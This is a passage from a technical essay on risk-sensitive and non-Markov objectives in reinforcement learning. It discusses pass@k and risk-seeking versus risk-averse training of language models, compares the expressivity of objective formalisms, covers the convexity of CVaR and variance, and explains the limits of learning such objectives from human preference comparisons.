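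Distributional preference learning predicts a distribution of utilities for each response. A wide distribution can indicate hidden context, meaning factors that affect preferences but are missing from the data, and the designer can apply a risk measure to the distribution. Suppose half of the raters value a response at 3 and the other half at −1, while everyone values a second response at 0.8. The first response has the higher mean (1 against 0.8), but the second has the higher CVaR at level 1/2 (0.8 against −1). Designers should consider what the spread represents before applying a risk measure. If it reflects ignorance about a fact, collecting more data may be better than caution. If it reflects lasting disagreement, the risk level determines how much weight to give to the people who would be worst off.

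A separate distribution for each response also does not show which raters disagree. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) criticises the method for ignoring that the same rater makes many judgements. Suppose a model makes two choices, and each can please group 1 or group 2. Every option has the same distribution, since half of the raters give it 1 and half give it 0. But pleasing group 1 twice gives the groups totals of 2 and 0, whereas pleasing each group once gives both a total of 1. As in the Low–High example, the separate distributions do not contain the covariance, which here is across raters instead of episodes.

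The paper instead looks for Pareto-optimal solutions, in which no group can gain without another losing. This rules out needless harm to a group but does not settle the conflict between groups, since totals of 2 and 0 in this example are as Pareto-optimal as 1 and 1.

### Pass@k and risk-seeking training

In mathematics, one excellent answer can be worth many failures if a checker can find it. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a prompt with success rate $p$,

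$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct, called pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.1$ and $k = 8$, this is 0.57. Its slope is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, so raising a success rate of 10% by one percentage point adds about 3.8 points to pass@8, while raising a success rate of 50% by one point adds only about 0.06. Both improvements raise the mean success rate equally. An objective that rewards pass@k therefore favours hard prompts, provided the model sometimes solves them, since without a correct answer there is nothing to reinforce.

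Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, obtain a similar effect with exponential utility. For each prompt they maximise

$$\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta r}\big], \qquad \eta>0,$$

which moves from the mean towards the highest reward as $\eta$ grows. Only the weight of each sampled response in the policy gradient changes. At $\eta = 2$, a correct answer to a prompt with a 10% success rate gets a weight of 1.75 instead of 0.9. At a success rate of 90%, it gets 0.05 instead of 0.1.

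In an example with 100 actions, the policy started out concentrated near an action with reward 0.6, and another action earned 1. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, but training with $\eta \ge 4$ found the better action. Very large values of $\eta$ slow learning.

They compared their method with GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks, using five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their method's pass@32 was about 4 percentage points higher on average, and on three of the models its pass@1, the ordinary accuracy, was about 2 points higher. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and one of the training sets, it scored 48.3% on pass@32 and 28.6% on pass@1, compared with 45.3% and 26.6% for GRPO. Two other methods, designed for pass@k, reached 49.8% and 51.0% on pass@32, but their pass@1 was slightly below GRPO's.

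The method gives up some reliability on easy problems. With the same model, 8% of problems were never solved under GRPO but sometimes solved under this method, and 3% were the reverse. Another 3% were always solved under GRPO but only usually solved under this method, and 1% were the reverse. For two of the five models, the untrained version was still at least as good when allowed very many attempts, so training had not expanded the set of problems they could solve.

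Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, report gains from the opposite approach, risk aversion. They group questions into bundles of five and score each bundle by its number of correct answers. The lowest-scoring 20% of bundles get extra weight and the top 20% get none. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.7% on six hard benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, and 40.4% for GRPO itself. On two of the benchmarks, the lead over DAPO is one or two problems out of 30. The mean reward during training was almost the same as with GRPO.

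When Ren and colleagues reversed the weights to favour the best bundles, the model's answers quickly became less varied. Its accuracy on an easier test stalled at 54%, while the risk-averse version reached 56%. Ren and colleagues conclude that risk-averse objectives are better than risk-seeking ones, which seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues.

The two papers appear to contradict each other because they deal with different sources of risk. Ren and colleagues rank bundles of different questions, so seeking high scores means training on easy questions. Jiang and colleagues compare answers to the same question, and seeking high scores there reinforces rare successes on hard questions. With rewards of 0 and 1, their objective and pass@k are both concave functions of each prompt's success rate, so seeking risk over responses is a form of aversion to uneven performance across prompts. For example,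 two prompts with success rates of 50% have an average pass@8 of nearly 1, while prompts with success rates of 10% and 90% average only 0.78.

A higher pass@k helps when the user can check several answers and pick a correct one. A programmer with a good set of tests can try 32 programs and keep one that works. A patient who asks a medical question sees one answer and may have no way to check it, so pass@1 matters more. The rewards in these experiments also depend only on the final answer, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning counts as a full success. An objective that reinforces rare successes on hard problems gives such answers extra weight.

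## Which formulations handle which objectives

Markov rewards cannot rank policies by variance, CVaR or state entropy, but objectives can be stated in many other ways. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms for specifying objectives. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, considering only stationary policies.

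### Inner and outer functions

The main formalisms differ in what they apply a function to. In the table, $G$ is the return, $J_1, \ldots, J_k$ are the expected returns under $k$ different rewards, and $f$ and $F$ can be any functions.

| Formalism | Score of a policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | $\mathbb{E}[G]$ | Mean return |
| Inner nonlinear reward | $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$ | Expected square root |
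| Inner multi-objective | $\mathbb{E}[f(G_1,\ldots,G_k)]$ | Smaller of two totals in each run, averaged |
| Function of trajectories | $\mathbb{E}[f(\tau)]$ | State entropy within one episode |
| Outer nonlinear reward | $f(\mathbb{E}[G])$ | Mean return of at least 5 |
| Outer multi-objective | $f(J_1,\ldots,J_k)$ | Smaller of two mean returns |
| Regularised reward | Expected sum of $r - \alpha F(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$ | Action-entropy bonus |
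| Function of occupancy | $f(d_\pi)$ | State entropy over many episodes |
| Function of the trajectory distribution | $f(P_\pi)$ | Variance, CVaR |

Inner forms apply the function to each run and then average the results, while outer forms average over runs and then apply the function. Suppose an agent gives one unit of food to one of two villages in each run, and the designer cares about the village that gets less. An agent that chooses by flipping a coin scores 0.5 under the outer form, because each village gets half a unit on average. It scores 0 under the inner form, because one village gets nothing in every run.

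Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of their expected returns. A single reward therefore cannot rank policies by the smaller of two expected returns, unless one is never larger than the other. It also cannot express lexicographic priorities between rewards that conflict only partly.

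With one reward and a strictly increasing $f$, the outer form ranks policies exactly as the mean does. Other functions are more useful. For example, an absolute value is enough to express Abel and colleagues' task of taking different actions in two states, which no Markov reward can express. If action 1 earns −1 in the first state and 1 in the second, and action 2 earns the reverse, a policy's two rewards have the same sign when it takes different actions and cancel when it repeats one, so the absolute value of their sum is higher for the acceptable policies.

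### Equivalences and separations

Inner nonlinear rewards are as expressive as arbitrary functions of trajectories. The proof chooses rewards and a discount so that the return records the whole trajectory. For example, if ten transitions are numbered 0 to 9, each gives a reward equal to its number, and the discount is 0.01, then a run that begins with transitions 3, 7 and 2 has a return that begins 3.0702. A function of the return can therefore depend on any detail of the run. A standard floating-point number holds about 16 digits, enough to record eight steps. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence needs unlimited precision and functions of any complexity.

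Outer multi-objective forms are as expressive as functions of occupancy because one can define a separate reward function for each transition that equals 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. The expected returns are then the occupancy measure. With 100 states and four actions, this takes 40,000 reward functions.

For stationary policies, which act the same way on every visit to a state, functions of occupancy are in turn as expressive as functions of the trajectory distribution. The occupancy measure determines the policy's action probabilities in every state it visits, and these, together with the transition probabilities, determine the probability of every trajectory. The equivalence fails for history-dependent policies, since the three policies in the Low–High example have the same occupancy but different trajectory distributions.

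For stationary policies, even the variance of the return is therefore a function of occupancy. If an agent without memory picks B with probability $q$ in the Low–High example, the variance is $\tfrac14 + q(1-q)$. In a larger problem, calculating the variance may require recovering the policy from its occupancy and working out the policy's returns, so being a function of occupancy does not make variance easy to optimise.

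Some formalisms can express objectives that others cannot. An outer function can reward a policy for giving a certain trajectory a probability of at least 1/2 and ignore any further increase. A function of trajectories cannot do this, because if making the trajectory more likely raises the score at all, it continues to do so above 1/2. Long-run average rewards and linear temporal logic, which scores a run by whether a formula such as "never leave the room" is true, can express sudden jumps in a policy's score that discounted rewards cannot. For example, an agent that leaves with probability 0.001 at every step is certain to leave eventually, so the formula scores it no better than an agent that leaves at once, but its discounted return is close to that of an agent that always stays. However, because a formula is only true or false, it cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order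 in a deterministic environment.

Regularised rewards, outer nonlinear rewards, long-run averages, temporal logic and reward machines (which use a small memory to select the current reward function) can each express an ordering that the other four cannot. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable in general, though they did not study tractability. Even if they are right, individual objectives within those formalisms can be easy to optimise. An arbitrary function of occupancy may be intractable, but convex optimisation can handle entropy, which is also a function of occupancy, in a small known process. The structure of the objective is therefore a better guide to choosing a method than the formalism it belongs to.

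### Linear, convex and concave objectives

We can find an objective's shape by flipping a fair coin before each run to decide which of two policies to follow. The resulting trajectory distribution is the average of the two policies' distributions. In the table, one policy always returns 0 and the other always returns 4, except in the last row, where one always visits L and the other always visits R.

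| Objective | Scores of the two policies | Average of the scores | Score with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected square root | 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR at level 1/2 | 0 and 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean minus variance | 0 and 4 | 2 | −2 |
| State entropy | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

Suppose a fair coin flip before each episode decides which of two policies to run. Expected utilities are linear in the trajectory distribution, so this mixture scores exactly the average of the two policies' scores. The same is true for any other objective that scores each episode separately, including single-episode entropy. CVaR and mean minus variance are convex, so the mixture never scores above the average, and therefore never above the better policy. Entropy measured across episodes and the negative divergence from an expert are concave, so the mixture can score higher than both policies.

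The convex objectives here have a common form. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, study risk measures that, written for returns instead of losses, are

$$\max_m \big\{ m + \mathbb{E}[u(G-m)] \big\}$$

for a concave $u$:

- $u(x) = \min(x,0)/\alpha$ gives CVaR.
- $u(x) = x - \lambda x^2$ gives the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.
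- $u(x) = (1-e^{-\lambda x})/\lambda$ gives the certainty equivalent of exponential utility.

For each $m$, the expression is an expected utility plus a constant, so it is linear, and its maximum over $m$ is convex. As with the earlier methods for CVaR and the variance penalty, the designer can search over $m$ and maximise an expected utility at each value. Exponential utility needs no search, because every $m$ ranks the policies in the same order. Blier-Wong and colleagues point out that an average of two CVaRs at different levels does not have this form, but it is a maximum over two parameters, one for each level. A spectral risk measure may require a maximum over functions.

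A concave objective is a minimum of linear functions instead. For entropy, each linear function is the expected return under some reward plus a constant, so the designer faces

$$\max_\pi \min_r \big\{ r\cdot d_\pi + \text{constant}(r) \big\},$$

which is the game against a player who sets the reward. Under that player's best reward, bad policies may tie with the optimal one, whereas with a convex objective every policy that is optimal for the best $m$ is also optimal for the original objective.

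Matching a return distribution is also a concave objective. By a classical duality theorem, the Wasserstein distance equals the largest difference in expected utility over all utilities with a slope between −1 and 1. The learner therefore plays against an opponent who chooses the utility of the return. This explains why distributional dynamic programming fails on the task, while Lazzati and Metelli's linear programme can solve it.

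According to *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021), VaR is neither convex nor concave in the return distribution. Even so, a random mixture of two policies cannot have a better VaR than the better of the two, because if at least a share α of runs falls at or below some return under both policies, the same is true of the mixture.

These results concern whole runs, so a deterministic optimum may require memory, as it does for single-episode entropy.

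### CVaR as a concave and a convex function

Textbooks often describe CVaR as concave for returns, or convex for losses. This is consistent with the table because the two refer to different kinds of mixing. Suppose investment A returns 0 or 2 and investment B independently returns 4 or 6, each with equal probability. Their CVaRs at level 1/2 are 0 and 4, which average 2.

| What the investor does | Possible returns | CVaR at level 1/2 |
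|---|---|---|
| Puts half the money in each | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| Flips a coin and puts everything in one | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1 |

Splitting money between two investments averages their random returns, so one investment can offset a bad result in the other. Flipping a coin to choose between them averages their distributions, which adds a risk factor, according to Acciaio and Svindland (2013) in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*. CVaR and the negative variance are both concave when returns are averaged and convex when distributions are averaged. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) explains this contrast as the difference between diversifying and throwing a die to choose between two models.

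An agent that randomises between policies follows one of them in each run, so it can only mix their return distributions. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) write CVaR for losses, where it is concave in the distribution, and note that this concavity helps to prove that risk-averse decision processes have non-randomised optimal policies.

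A side payment can offset the drop in CVaR caused by the coin. If the holder of B pays 2 to the holder of A, either investment leaves its holder with 2 or 4. The CVaR with the coin is then 2, the average of the original scores. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that this property, together with aversion to spread and the rule that a sure amount is worth itself, characterises the family of measures that reduce to a search over $m$.

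### Objectives, formulations and costs

The next table applies to finite processes. "Collected reward" means the reward so far, which a policy can also track through the stock or the remaining budget. Under discounting, the policy may also need the step number. The fourth column shows whether some deterministic policy with the listed memory is optimal.

| Objective | Information about behaviour | Memory | Deterministic optimum? | Formulation | Main cost |
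|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | Occupancy | None | Yes | Bellman equation or linear programme | Polynomial in states and actions |
| Exponential utility, undiscounted | Return distribution | None, or step number | Yes | Bellman recursion with certainty equivalents | Rare runs dominate sample estimates |
| Other expected utilities | Return distribution | Collected reward | Yes | Dynamic programming on the enlarged state | States multiplied by possible totals |
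| CVaR of the return | Return distribution | Collected reward | Yes | Search over the target | Enlarged state; few runs inform the tail |
| Mean minus variance of the return | Return distribution | Collected reward | Yes | Search over the centre $c$ | One enlarged problem per value of $c$ |
| Nested CVaR | Risk at each step | None, or step number | Yes | Nested Bellman recursion | Little extra computation; no plain meaning for the total |
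| Mean minus variance of single rewards | Occupancy | None | Yes | Search over the centre $c$ | One standard problem per value of $c$ |
| State entropy, many episodes | Occupancy | None | Often not | Game or policy gradient | Repeated learning and density estimation |
| State entropy, one episode | Trajectory distribution | Visit counts | Yes | Planning with a reward on histories | NP-hard |
| Matching an expert's occupancy | Occupancy | None | Only if a deterministic policy has that occupancy | Game against a discriminator | Many trial runs |
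| Matching an expert's return distribution | Return distribution | Collected reward | Often not | Linear programme on the enlarged state | Programme grows with possible totals |
| Mean return with a cost limit | Occupancy | None | Often not | Linear programme or varying penalty | The current policy may oscillate with a varying penalty |
| Reward minus KL penalty in a language model | Response distribution | Text so far, already in the state | No | Policy gradient towards a target distribution | Training may miss the target |

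Ávila Pires and colleagues allow rewards and stock to be vectors, which covers the inner form of the two-village problem, but the memory grows quickly with the number of rewards. If each total can take 501 values, two totals have 251,001 combinations and three have about 126 million. The outer form needs no memory, because it depends only on the two mean returns.

### Learning an objective from human feedback

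Reward learning is meant for cases where a designer cannot write down the objective but people can judge attempts. Subramani and colleagues cite as an example a 2017 system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that used human judgements to teach a simulated agent to do backflips. Its reward model, like many since, assigns a number to each transition. This approach relies on the assumption that a Markov reward can express what people want.

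If people judge a run by the square root of its return, a reward model that uses the run's history can represent their judgments. In the Low–High example, a reward machine that stores the first reward can assign action B different values after Low and after High. So can a model that takes the whole run as input, as reward models for language models usually do when they score a complete response.

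A model that scores single runs cannot represent a preference for low variance, a good lower tail or uniform exploration, and comparisons of single runs do not reveal these preferences. Suppose three people judge policies by mean return, expected square root of return and CVaR. Shown two runs, all three prefer the one with the higher return. Similarly, someone who wants the agent to visit states L and R equally often has no reason to prefer a visit to one over a visit to the other, so they give the same answers as someone who does not care where the agent goes. A researcher could distinguish these people by asking them to compare gambles or batches of runs. For CVaR at level 0.05, a batch needs about 20 runs for its worst 5% to include one full run.

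Learning methods get some information about the size of the difference between two runs from how often people choose one over the other. But people may also choose inconsistently because the runs are hard to tell apart, so these frequencies are an uncertain guide to people's attitudes to risk.

The practical alternative is to learn an ordinary reward and choose the risk measure by hand, as Chaudhary and colleagues did for language models. The preferred policy then depends on the sizes of the learned returns as well as their order. At level 0.9, an even gamble on 0 or 3 has a CVaR of 1.33 and beats a sure 1. If the model has learned the square roots of these returns, it still ranks every pair of runs correctly, but the gamble's CVaR is 0.77 and the sure 1 wins. VaR avoids this problem because an increasing transformation of all returns leaves its ranking of policies unchanged, but it doesn't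 depend on how bad the worst returns are.

CVaR can also magnify errors in the learned reward. Shapiro and Li show that an arbitrarily small contamination of the distribution can change CVaR by any amount, whereas VaR is robust to it.

Researchers have made early attempts to learn reward machines, temporal-logic formulas and long-run average rewards from data, and Subramani and colleagues call for more such work. All three formalisms score each run separately, so none can capture a preference about the spread of returns or the evenness of state visits across runs.
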